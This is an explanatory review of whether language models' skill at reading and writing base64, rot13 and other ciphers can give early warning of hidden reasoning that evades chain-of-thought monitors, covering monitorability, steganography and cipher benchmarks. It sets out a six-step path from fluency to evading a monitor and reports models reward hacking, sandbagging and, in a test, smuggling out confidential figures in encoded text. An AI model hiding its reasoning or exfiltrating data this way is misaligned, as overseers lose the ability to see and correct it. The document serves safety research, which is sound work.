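# Encoding and cipher fluency in language models as an early warning of hidden reasoning

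## Why encoded text matters for monitoring AI reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives an answer. The most capable current systems, usually called reasoning models, routinely produce one, and for a hard mathematics problem or a programming job it may include thousands of words of notes, trial calculations and second thoughts. Developers read these notes, mostly with the help of other AI models, to catch a system that is about to do something it should not. This check works only while the notes are legible. A model that could reason in a code its overseers cannot read, or in harmless-looking prose with a second meaning, would evade it.

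Language models can already translate text into and out of some simple codes. This skill is easy to measure, so its growth might give early warning of hidden reasoning.

### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token in a single pass through a stack of processing layers, with information moving up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It explains that the number of layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, limits how many steps, each depending on the last, a model can take before it must output a token. To bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom,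 the model must write it as a token and read that token on the next pass. The chain of thought therefore works as a kind of memory, much as paper does for a person doing long division.

A long problem does not always force a model to write out its reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) illustrates this with two puzzles. The first is to add up a list of numbers and find the remainder after dividing by three. A transformer can do much of the addition in parallel, so it may not need to write out any steps, even for a long list. The second is to track a ball under one of five cups as the cups are shuffled. Each shuffle acts on the result of the last. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, a transformer of fixed size can follow only a bounded number of shuffles internally and must write down where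 the ball is to follow more.

Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for two claims. The first, that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, is better supported because it follows from the architecture. The second is that people can read the chain of thought. This is only a default that models learn from training on human text, and the architecture does not require the token "dog" to mean a dog. A model that encoded its reasoning would still need its chain of thought for hard enough tasks, but people could not read it.

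The architectural claim also applies to fewer tasks than it once did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can complete a far wider set of tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also cite press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that Astra uses a "looped" design. This design runs information through some layers repeatedly, which allows more steps before the model writes anything. Some tasks are still hard enough to require written reasoning.

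Models also write out a good deal of reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. A monitor can use the reasoning in both cases, but a propensity is a weaker basis for trust because training or circumstances can change it while the model's abilities stay the same.

### What a monitor does with the text

A CoT monitor is a person or, more often, another AI model that reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. When it flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. Korbak and colleagues report that the signs are sometimes explicit, citing models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" while exploiting flaws in their own scoring or manipulating data. They attribute this explicitness to training, which rewards the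 final answer and mostly leaves the chain of thought ungraded, so there is little direct pressure for the text to look good.

Reading a model's reasoning matters most when its actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a safety test, its answers alone will not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose (sandbagging), but its written reasoning might. OpenAI gives this example to explain why it does not rely on a monitor that receives only actions. The monitor it runs on Astra in production receives the model's inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and their results together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

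Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes treating the absence of dangerous reasoning in a model's chain of thought as evidence of safety. This argument holds only if the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought and the monitor can see any dangerous reasoning the model writes. Encoded text threatens the second condition. If a model can plan an escape from its server in a code the monitor can't read, a transcript with no visible dangerous reasoning is not good evidence that the model is safe.

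### Encodings, ciphers and invented codes

An encoding is a fixed public rule for rewriting text in other symbols, and reversing it requires no secret. The most common example is Base64, which programs use to send data through channels that accept only ordinary characters. It turns every three letters of plain English into four symbols from a set of 64, so "dog" becomes "ZG9n".

A cipher is a rule meant to hide the meaning of a text. Rot13, for example, shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, so "dog" becomes "qbt". The distinction between encodings and ciphers is not sharp. The rule for rot13 is so widely known that it offers no real secrecy, and Guo, describing experiments on encoded reasoning, groups base64 and rot13 as "simple ciphers", along with the even simpler method of placing a dot between letters.

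An invented code has no public rule. An experimenter or a model makes it up, for instance by letting "river" stand for yes and "candle" for no. Such a code may also develop unintentionally. Schulz describes "linguistic drift", in which a model's working language gradually departs from English during training, the way isolated communities come to speak differently.

For monitoring, how a model uses a code matters more than which code it uses. Encoded reasoning means solving a problem step by step in text that an ordinary reader can't understand but that isn't disguised as something innocent. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), researchers trained an open model to do this in rot13 while still answering in English. In one test question, the model has to name the capital of the home state of America's first female astronaut in space. The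 intermediate steps are Sally Ride and California, which in rot13 are "Fnyyl Evqr" and "Pnyvsbeavn". A reader who can't decode these words can still see that they aren't normal English.

Steganographic messaging means hiding already known information inside innocent-looking text. For example, a model that had the word "California" in its prompt could hide it in a recipe by starting successive sentences with C, A, L and so on, without having to work out any new information.

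Steganographic reasoning combines the two, with the model carrying out a computation inside text that appears to be about something else. In the same example, the model would have to arrive at Sally Ride, hide her name in the recipe, read it back out to get to California, and hide that too, while still producing text that passes as a recipe. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn messaging and encoded reasoning far more readily than steganographic reasoning.

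Papers use "encoded reasoning" and "steganography" inconsistently, so a reader can mistake a result about one behaviour for a result about another. Skaf and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, use "steganographic" for what Schulz and colleagues class as undisguised encoded reasoning. Zolkowski and colleagues, in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, count encoded reasoning as a type of steganography, whereas Schulz's earlier solo paper counts steganography as a type of encoded reasoning. Karpov, who prefers "ciphered reasoning" for the undisguised kind, gives the most convenient test, which is whether a reader can tell that something is being hidden.

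### Six steps from fluency to evasion

Encoding fluency is how accurately a model can read and write encoded or enciphered text without using software tools or writing out intermediate steps. Six conditions must hold for this fluency to lead to a model evading its monitor by using a code.

1. The model can read the code: given "qbt", it recovers "dog".
2. It can write the code, and keep writing it over whole paragraphs without slipping.
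3. It can compute in the code. With its intermediate results in that form, it solves problems that it could not solve with no written reasoning.
4. It can make the text look innocent.
5. It can do all this in its own chain of thought, and not just in an answer where a user has asked for it.
6. The result gets past the monitor.

None of these follows automatically from the one before. The gap between translating and computing is the best documented. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) tested up to ten models on each of 28 ciphers and found that accuracy on mathematics problems could fall sharply when a model reasoned in a cipher, even one it translated accurately into English. This seems similar to how a person who reads French easily may still do arithmetic in English, though the gap in models seems wider.

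OpenAI's testing of Astra showed that a model can encode text without disguising it well. In one exercise, Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both smuggled out the same confidential sales figures. Astra usually put them in the comments of a web page, in conspicuous blocks of base64 or hexadecimal (both standard encodings). Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures more crudely, and OpenAI states that Astra was no less intent on concealing them.

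Models have less control over their chain of thought than over their answers. Schulz and colleagues therefore switched the chain of thought off and ran their experiments in the visible answer, so that weak control would not be mistaken for weak skill at hiding. The monitor is usually a capable language model too. Guo and colleagues found that models reason best in the ciphers most common in their training data, and a monitor trained on similar text has probably seen those ciphers. The codes a model uses most fluently are therefore likely to be the easiest for a monitor to read.

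If a monitor lets gibberish through, a model might not disguise its encoded reasoning. Schulz expects deliberate encoding, if it comes, to begin with openly strange language, since that is simpler than steganography. A model can also evade a monitor without a code, by leaving the incriminating step unwritten or describing it in bland terms. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for CoT monitoring to work: the reasoning must exist in text and be necessary, it must be readable, it must reflect the real computation, the monitor must catch harm, and the text must add something to what actions already reveal. Codes mainly affect readability and whether the text reflects the real computation, so even a perfect warning about codes would not cover the other ways monitoring can fail.

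A model with all six abilities might still never use them, and a test of ability cannot settle whether it will. Davies and Bearman make this point about control over the chain of thought, which a model may have without using it to obscure its reasoning. A model might hide its reasoning because it has a goal its overseers would reject. Training could also lead it to do so without any intention. If developers penalise certain content in the chain of thought, they reward any wording that avoids the penalty, and that wording may be a code. Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offered three possible explanations: too little training pressure to hide, too little control over the chain of thought, and the difficulty of the skill itself. Encoding fluency is relevant, at most, to the last of these.

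### The case for fluency as a leading indicator

A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to warn of. Building permits are a leading indicator of housing construction, while the count of finished houses is a lagging one. In CoT monitoring, Davies and Bearman class the monitor's detection rate as a lagging indicator because models are already getting past the monitor by the time the rate drops. Developers would like to know sooner, while there is time to change the training or build other safeguards.

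OpenAI already treats one capability test as such a warning. In March 2026 it described its tests of CoT controllability, meaning how often a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought, as a "canary eval", and undertook to report the results alongside future models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks controllability together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and calls both imperfect proxies. Encoding fluency comes at the start of the chain and controllability only at the fifth step, so fluency should, on the face of it, change earlier.

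Decoding ability is easy to test. A short program can encode a few hundred sentences and score a model's attempts to decode them. The test requires no monitor, staged wrongdoing, or access to raw chains of thought, which developers have reasons to keep private. Testing evasion directly takes much more work. For one of its sabotage evaluations, OpenAI built working imitations of its own access-control, storage and routing services inside an isolated environment. A decoding test may also be harder for a model to game. Schulz worries that a model could deliberately fail a test of encoded reasoning to seem harmless, but a request to decode a line of base64 looks routine and gives fewer hints about the tester's purpose.

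To reason in a code, a model must be able to write its intermediate steps in that code reliably and read them back. It must therefore have both skills by the time it computes in the code or uses it to hide a computation.

Even if hidden reasoning depends on fluency in encoded text, measuring that fluency would not necessarily give useful warning. Fluency could appear at the same time as the abilities that depend on it. It could also appear years earlier and stay high, in which case it would not show when those abilities were close. And the codes that are easy to test are public ones such as base64, while a model might need a code that no tester has thought of to get past a capable monitor.

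## Measuring how well models read and write encoded text

A claim that a model can "read ciphers" may be based on any of four tasks. Decoding with a known rule means recovering the plain text when the prompt names the code, such as base64. Encoding with a known rule means turning plain text into the named code. Breaking an unknown cipher means working out the rule as well as applying it, either from the coded text alone or with a few solved examples. Answering directly in a code means writing a reply in base64 or rot13 without writing it in English first. Some models do one of these tasks almost perfectly and fail another completely, so using fluency as an early warning requires a separate score for each task.

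### What tools and written working do to a score

One line of Python can encode or decode base64, so a model that can run code will get nearly everything right on a test of encoding or decoding with a known rule. Such a test shows only that the model called the right function. Writing out the steps helps almost as much with a simple cipher. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a rot13 message asking them to call him Christopher. DeepSeek's model took 21 seconds to convert the message letter by letter. For example, it took P, the 16th letter, added 13 and subtracted 26 to get 3, which is C. It then greeted him by name, but it might not have managed this without writing out the steps. OpenAI's and Google's models also got the name right, but their interfaces displayed only fragments of their thinking, so it is hard to tell how much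 working they needed.

Encoding fluency is a model's score when it can neither call a tool nor write out the conversion step by step. This condition matters most for monitoring because a monitor can find a call to a base64 function or a letter-by-letter conversion in the record, but a model that converts text directly leaves no such evidence.

Tests of cipher-breaking usually let the model write out its working, since finding an unknown rule takes trial and error. They differ in how much they tell the model about the task. Every deciphering puzzle in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) uses the same request, in which the user says a friend sent the note and asks for help decoding the hidden message. CipherBench, an older test that inspired these puzzles, sent only the ciphertext, so a model could also fail by not realising there was anything to decipher.

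A model that is told the name of a cipher may still have to break it if it doesn't know the rule the name refers to. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a cipher test with three levels of difficulty. The easy questions use rot13 and Morse code, and the middle ones use alphabet shifts of a stated size. The hardest refer to one of four invented alphabets by a name such as "scramble1". The model has never seen these alphabets, so it can only guess unless it has a tool that holds the mapping.

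Tests that require a model to answer in a code usually forbid plain-text working, and a single pass-or-fail mark does not distinguish between different failures. A log on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, *base64 qanda.py.TestBase64Thought mistral medium*, records an example. The prompt gave Mistral Medium, an early model from the French company Mistral, a question in base64 and an instruction to answer entirely in base64. The question asked for the year after George Washington's birth, which is 1733. The model replied partly in English, decoded the question as one about the number of letters in the alphabet, settled on 26, and encoded this as "MWY=", which decodes to "1f". It misread the question, broke the required format and encoded its own answer incorrectly, but the test recorded only "False".

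Some models that write fluent English cannot reason in rot13. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to reason in rot13 about the capital of Hawaii. None of them produced legible rot13, although some prompts included a table of letters and a worked example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce it.

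### Marking an answer that is almost right

Even a simple decoding test needs a rule for marking near misses, as base64 shows. To encode the word "Man", a computer takes the standard number for each letter (77, 97 and 110) and writes each number as eight binary digits (01001101, 01100001, 01101110). It joins these 24 digits and splits them into four groups of six (010011, 010110, 000101, 101110), which are 19, 22, 5 and 46 in decimal. In the base64 alphabet, A to Z stand for 0 to 25 and a to z for 26 to 51, followed by the ten digits and two other symbols, so the result is "TWFu".

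The cuts can fall partway through a letter. The W, for instance, carries the last two digits of "M" and the first four of "a". The code for a word therefore depends on where the word starts, whereas rot13 always turns "d" into "q". On its own, "dog" becomes "ZG9n", but "a dog" becomes "YSBkb2c=" (the equals sign is padding), which doesn't contain "ZG9n".

Now suppose that a model answers "TWFv". Only the last of the 24 binary digits is wrong, and the answer decodes to "Mao". The strictest score, exact match, gives it 0. A common alternative gives partial credit using the Levenshtein distance, d, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The normalised Levenshtein similarity is

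1 − d / (length of the longer text).

Turning "Mao" into "Man" takes one substitution, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the scorer compared the codes "TWFv" and "TWFu" instead of the decoded words, the same answer would get 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The right score to use depends on the text. A stolen password is useless if one character is wrong, but a reader can easily understand an English sentence with several wrong characters.

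Exact match also gets much harder as texts get longer. If a model gets each character right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n characters right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per character, it reproduces a 100-character text perfectly about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. The share of perfect answers for texts of three lengths is as follows.

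| Accuracy per character | 20 characters | 100 characters | 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

If models improve steadily, each making a tenth as many errors as the last, exact match on 100-character texts could go from nearly zero to 37% to 90%, and the ability would seem to have arrived all at once. Testers who used 1,000-character texts would see the same jump one model later. Those who plotted average similarity would see roughly 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

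This matters for a leading indicator because a sudden jump in exact match may come from the length of the test strings rather than a change in the pace of progress. Plotting the error rate per character on a logarithmic scale would show the steady improvement directly. Treating errors as independent is still a simplification. If a model drops one base64 symbol near the start, every later group of six bits shifts and most of the remaining text decodes to gibberish.

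### Base64Bench

*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, measures how fluently models encode and decode base64. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, built it after asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent a transcript of an AI agent setting up covert communication. The fictional agent encoded some credentials in base64, cut the result into 32-character blocks and passed them off as ID numbers in a log. Gemini wrote the script's supposed output itself, without running any code. When Barton-Cooper decoded this output, he was surprised to recover most of the credentials. Most of the errors were in the long random key, and they would have made the theft useless in practice.

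The benchmark has 34 types of string with 50 randomly generated samples of each, 1,700 in all. Each model encoded and decoded every string, which made 3,400 questions. Some strings are familiar text, such as "Hello World", error messages, web addresses and shell commands. Others imitate ID numbers, access keys and login tokens. The longest are blocks of random characters, including imitation private keys of about 1,700 characters and strings of about 3,200. The models had to output only the converted string. GPT-5 ran at its "minimal" reasoning setting because OpenAI's interface did not let Barton-Cooper switch reasoning off completely, though he saw no sign that the model used any.

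For decoding, the score is the similarity between the model's answer and the original string. For encoding, a program decodes the model's answer and compares the result with the original. If the answer doesn't decode, the model gets 0, which can be harsh. For example, a standard decoder rejects "TWF" because base64 comes in groups of four symbols, but someone working by hand could still recover "Ma" from it. Barton-Cooper points out that the rule lowers similarity scores slightly but doesn't change the share of perfect answers.

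Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9% of its answers perfect, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5 with 65.8%. Three newer or larger Claude models are missing because they refused too often or set off safety filters, and Barton-Cooper suspects they would have scored highest. The smallest models performed very poorly.

When answers with a similarity of at least 0.95 also counted as correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 91.6% and Sonnet 4 to 89.7%. The effect of this looser standard depends on the length of the string. In a string shorter than 20 characters, one error takes the similarity below 0.95, so the looser standard makes no difference. In a string of 130 characters, it allows six errors. The whole improvement therefore comes from longer strings, many of which were imitation keys and tokens. A real key or token with six errors would be useless.

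Most of the models decoded better than they encoded, and the gap was large for GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4, the best encoder, was one of the exceptions. A combined score would obscure the difference between the two skills, which matters because an agent smuggling out a key in base64 has to encode it, while the model monitoring the agent only has to decode it.

The gap between familiar and random text was even wider. All but the smallest models were good or perfect at encoding common words and technical text. Of the random strings of about 130 characters, the length of a typical login token, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% perfectly and decoded 58%. No model encoded any of the private keys or the 3,200-character strings.

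A steady error rate would be enough to explain that last result, even though it looks like a hard limit. If errors are independent, encoding 42% of 130-character strings correctly corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per character. At that rate, a model would correctly encode roughly one 800-character string in 200, and a 1,700-character key almost never. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one of the 50 strings of about 800 characters. It also decoded one whole private key, although its 58% decoding rate would suggest odds of about one in 1,200. Two successes don't prove much, but they are consistent with errors coming in clusters, which would leave more strings error-free.

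Barton-Cooper takes the results on random strings as evidence that the larger models have learned something like the base64 procedure rather than just memorising common examples. The models can't have memorised whole random strings, but base64 encodes each group of three characters separately, and there are only 238,328 possible groups of three letters and digits. A model that had memorised the encodings of many of these groups could encode random strings without doing any binary arithmetic, so the benchmark alone can't show how the models do it.

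### Breaking ciphers from examples

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how well models break ciphers, and both are often cited as evidence that models handle ciphers poorly. For *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) wrote 262 short texts that people might want to encrypt, such as medical details or passport numbers, and enciphered each one in nine ways to make 2,358 problems. In each problem, the model saw three pairs of plain and enciphered text and had to infer the rule, then decipher a new text. The main score counted only exact matches.

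Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 45.1% exact matches, followed by OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 with 40.6% and DeepSeek-R1 with 25.9%. GPT-4o got 8.8%, and several open models got less than 1%. Scores varied hugely between ciphers.

| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Shifts each letter 13 places | 83 | 60 | 38 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z | 75 | 79 | 3 |
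| Polybius | Replaces letters with grid coordinates | 73 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by amounts set by a keyword | 2 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 64 | 15 | 25 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters | 7 | 32 | 2 |
| DualAvgCode | Custom multi-step code | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| ParityShift | Alters letters according to odd or even codes | 58 | 12 | 1 |
| WordShift | Rotates the letters in each word | 39 | 30 | 8 |

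Models can struggle with encodings that people find easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled swapped neighbouring letters correctly only 7% of the time, and o1 had trouble with text written backwards. o1's best result relative to Claude came on DualAvgCode, which Li and colleagues modelled on a puzzle OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1, so that comparison may favour o1.

Most failures seem to come from not finding the rule rather than from slips in applying it. Slips would compound with length, so accuracy would fall sharply on longer texts. On texts averaging 70 characters, o1 got 48% right. If its errors were independent, its accuracy would drop to about 15% on texts averaging 182 characters, but it got 34%. Claude's accuracy barely changed, going from 48.7% to 47.9%.

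Li and colleagues also reran the test with the name of the cipher in the prompt, which makes the task much closer to decoding with a known rule. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 26% to 58%, while Claude's rose by only 5 points. They conclude that reasoning models benefit from such hints and ordinary chat models mostly do not, but some of their results don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o (a later version than the one above) is a chat model, and its score rose from 6% to 18%, while a reasoning version of Gemini gained only 2 points.

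A model can also get a text right partly by guessing. Li and colleagues noticed that models often wrote a synonym of the enciphered word, as if they had deciphered part of the sentence and filled in the rest. To test this, they added noise to 40 especially predictable texts. Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%.

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, tested language models on 501 texts, each encoded separately with nine schemes. The prompts asked the models to explain their thinking and included either no examples or one example for each scheme. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deciphered 98% of the texts encoded with a three-place alphabet shift, 96% of those in Morse code and 92% of those in Atbash. On the other six schemes, it deciphered 0% or 1%. One of these was the Bacon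 cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five and which the researchers had classed as easy. They attribute the poor result to the cipher's rarity in training text and the large number of tokens it uses.

They report both exact match and similarity, which can diverge. On the three-place shift, GPT-4o-mini got only 41% of the texts exactly right but had an average similarity of 0.86, so it could evidently read most of the message but kept making small mistakes. On AES, the modern standard for encryption, no model deciphered anything without examples, yet average similarities were still around 0.2. Nobody can decrypt AES with a random key, so wrong answers probably score about 0.2 just by sharing some letters with the right ones. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's overall similarity of 0.38 could come from this chance overlap.

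The failures on RSA, another modern method, need a different caveat. Real RSA relies on numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor, but Maskey and colleagues used 3,233, which is 53 times 61. A number this small limits the method to encrypting about one character at a time, and each character gets the same code every time, so a short program could easily break it. The near-zero scores therefore show how models perform by prompt alone, not how strong RSA is.

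The two benchmarks also give different scores for the same skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% on Atbash in one and 75% in the other. Differences in prompts, lengths and the texts themselves may each explain some of the gap. *CipherBank* is full of names and numbers that a model can't guess from context, and both kinds of model often got names wrong. Maskey and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with Shakespearean English, where exact matches fell by 9 percentage points for Claude and 16 for GPT-4o. A test built on predictable English partly measures how well a model predicts English, so scores on random strings are better evidence of whether a model could smuggle out a password.

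Maskey and colleagues also asked the models to name the scheme, which is easier than reading the message and may not require reading it at all. One part of *ACTS* (2026), a later test of the same skill, uses file size to guess the scheme. GPT-4o and Claude got noticeably better at naming schemes when they saw an example of each. A monitor that can name a scheme without reading the message could still flag the text for a closer look.

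### Breaking ciphers with software in 2026

The 2025 scores are badly out of date as a guide to which ciphers models can break. The Straits Times reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that Carter Church had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for six hours to solve a coded letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. People had failed to solve it for more than two centuries.

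*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the same model broke a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. A user pointed it to a web page of unbroken messages and asked whether it could break any of them. The model picked the most promising one and guessed that the text contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row. It then wrote an Enigma simulator in Python and C++, along with a software version of the bombe, the machine wartime codebreakers used to search for keys. It ran the search until it found the right key.

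This is far harder than anything in *CipherBank*, but it required little or no encoding fluency, because the model worked out the strategy and wrote programs to do the converting. Those programs would also be easy to see in the record of the model's actions.

Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) dismiss Vigenère and similar ciphers as toys. Their benchmark, *CryptanalysisBench*, has 191 tasks based on real cryptographic schemes, mostly losing entries from public competitions to set standards. The model works as an agent on an isolated computer with the scheme's source code. It must submit a program that carries out an attack, which the benchmark reruns with new secrets to check that it works. If the attack only has to tell two cases apart, where guessing would succeed half the time, it must succeed in at least 17 of 20 rounds.

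Five models succeeded on 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Claude Mythos 5 did best, succeeding on 42. Two of the models independently found an attack that recovers the full secret key of an encryption scheme called SpoC. Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported this attack before. Success rates were between 4% and 9% on the full-strength versions of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, or only one too slow for the first group, so the benchmark can still measure a lot of improvement. When models failed on the easier schemes, they had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time turning it into working code, so the benchmark mainly tests mathematics and programming.

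Models did much worse without software, at least early in the year. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.1 text enciphered with a fixed letter substitution, without naming the original language, and asked it to decipher the text and then translate it. It usually guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, and it failed to undo the cipher. The standard way to break such a cipher is to count how often each letter occurs, which requires a lot of text and is tedious without a program. GPT-5.1 is also several releases older than Astra, so the contrast with the Enigma result reflects a better model as well as better tools.

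None of these 2026 tests scores encoding and decoding separately with the model working unaided, as *Base64Bench* does. A model that can break Enigma with software it wrote might still make a mistake every hundred characters when it writes base64 directly.

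## Where the skill comes from and how it has grown

Developers have little reason to train a model to write base64 without tools, since a simple program can do it. The skill is probably a by-product of pretraining, the first stage of training, on internet text that includes base64 attachments, rot13 spoilers and tutorials on secret writing. That would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that models tend to be better at ciphers that are more common in training data. A model that has only memorized pieces of common codes will fail on a new one, but a model that has learned a general procedure could pick up a newly invented code that a monitor may not know.

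### Letters, bits and tokens

A program cuts text into tokens and passes the model one number for each, so the model never receives the text as a row of letters. The word "stay" usually arrives as a single number, which doesn't show that the word begins with s. To write "stay" in rot13, a model has to know how the token is spelled, shift each letter 13 places, and find tokens that spell "fgnl".

Spelling is a small part of the difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023), a study of how training on next-word prediction shapes what models can do, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 words that each fit in one token. GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right and GPT-4 got 99.9%.

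Enciphered text is harder for models because it breaks into many small tokens. A common word such as "station" often has its own token, but its rot13 form, "fgngvba", is too rare to get one. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Maskey and colleagues, found that texts averaging about 96 tokens in plain English took 238 after an alphabet shift, although the number of letters stayed the same. In the Bacon cipher, which replaces each letter with five, they took 760.

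The extra tokens can't explain every failure. The rail fence cipher, which rearranges letters instead of replacing them, adds slightly fewer tokens than an alphabet shift does, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet deciphered nearly all the shifted texts and almost none of the rail fence ones. A model can undo a shift one letter at a time, whereas undoing a rearrangement requires tracking every letter's position, which is probably hard when tokens vary in length.

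Base64 adds another mismatch, since tokens needn't line up with the blocks of four symbols that each stand for three letters.

### Memory or procedure

When a model converts text correctly despite all this, it may have memorised that particular example. "Hello World" appears online next to "SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=" often enough for a model to recall the pair. Alternatively, the model may have learned a procedure that works on any text. A third possibility, between these two, is that it has memorised a lookup table. A model that has memorised that a becomes n, b becomes o and so on can write anything in rot13, including a random password, and still be unable to shift letters by 12 places.

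A model that decodes random strings, such as those in *Base64Bench*, can't be relying on remembered phrases, but it could still be using a memorized table of small pieces. Rare Caesar shifts are more informative, because a table for rot13 is useless for rot12, while a general procedure handles both. A model can't have memorized a table for a code invented after its training, so it must work out the rule from the prompt.

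### Shift ciphers without written working

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts, including rare ones. They enciphered 100 ordinary sentences from a news site with each shift, told the models which shift they had used, showed them one worked example and asked for the plain text. They also counted how often each shift appeared in C4, a large collection of web text. Three shifts were much more common than the rest: 13, which forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, which is the simplest to explain.

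GPT-4 got 82% of the sentences exactly right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with rot13. It got under 3% right with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with rot13 and none with any other shift. A general procedure for shifting letters by one place or three would also work for two, so GPT-4 evidently had no such procedure that it could carry out without written steps.

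GPT-4 did worse on rot13 than on shifts of 1 and 3, even though rot13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of forum posts and tutorials from C4's.

The content of the encoded sentence also affected accuracy, which wouldn't happen if the model simply applied a rule. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary rot13 sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its mistakes tended to make sentences more plausible. In sentences with odd words planted in them, it decoded "of their owl" as "of their own" and "otters" as "others".

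These errors are what one would expect from a system that weighs how well a candidate text fits the cipher against how likely that text is to begin with. Given an enciphered message c, such a system chooses the text m with the highest value of

P(c | m) × P(m).

If the model knows the rule perfectly, P(c | m) is 1 for the right text and 0 for every other, so P(m) makes no difference. The less certain the model is of the rule, the more P(m) affects the answer. GPT-4's rot10 answers were on average 68 single-character edits from the right text, compared with 3 for rot13, and were often well-known sayings. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor who founded a university as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

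The formula also suggests why encoding text is harder than decoding it. Enciphered text is nearly always improbable, so when a model must produce it, the low P(m) makes the right answer less likely. GPT-4 encoded only 21% of ordinary sentences correctly in rot13, less than half its score for decoding them.

A small change to a familiar code lowered GPT-4's accuracy. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". McCoy and colleagues invented "Boar Etruscan", which adds "uv" instead. GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

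### What written working adds

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B could decode single seven-letter words written in a shift cipher. Without writing out its steps, GPT-4 got none right at most shifts. When the prompt had it decode one letter per line, it averaged 32% accuracy. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

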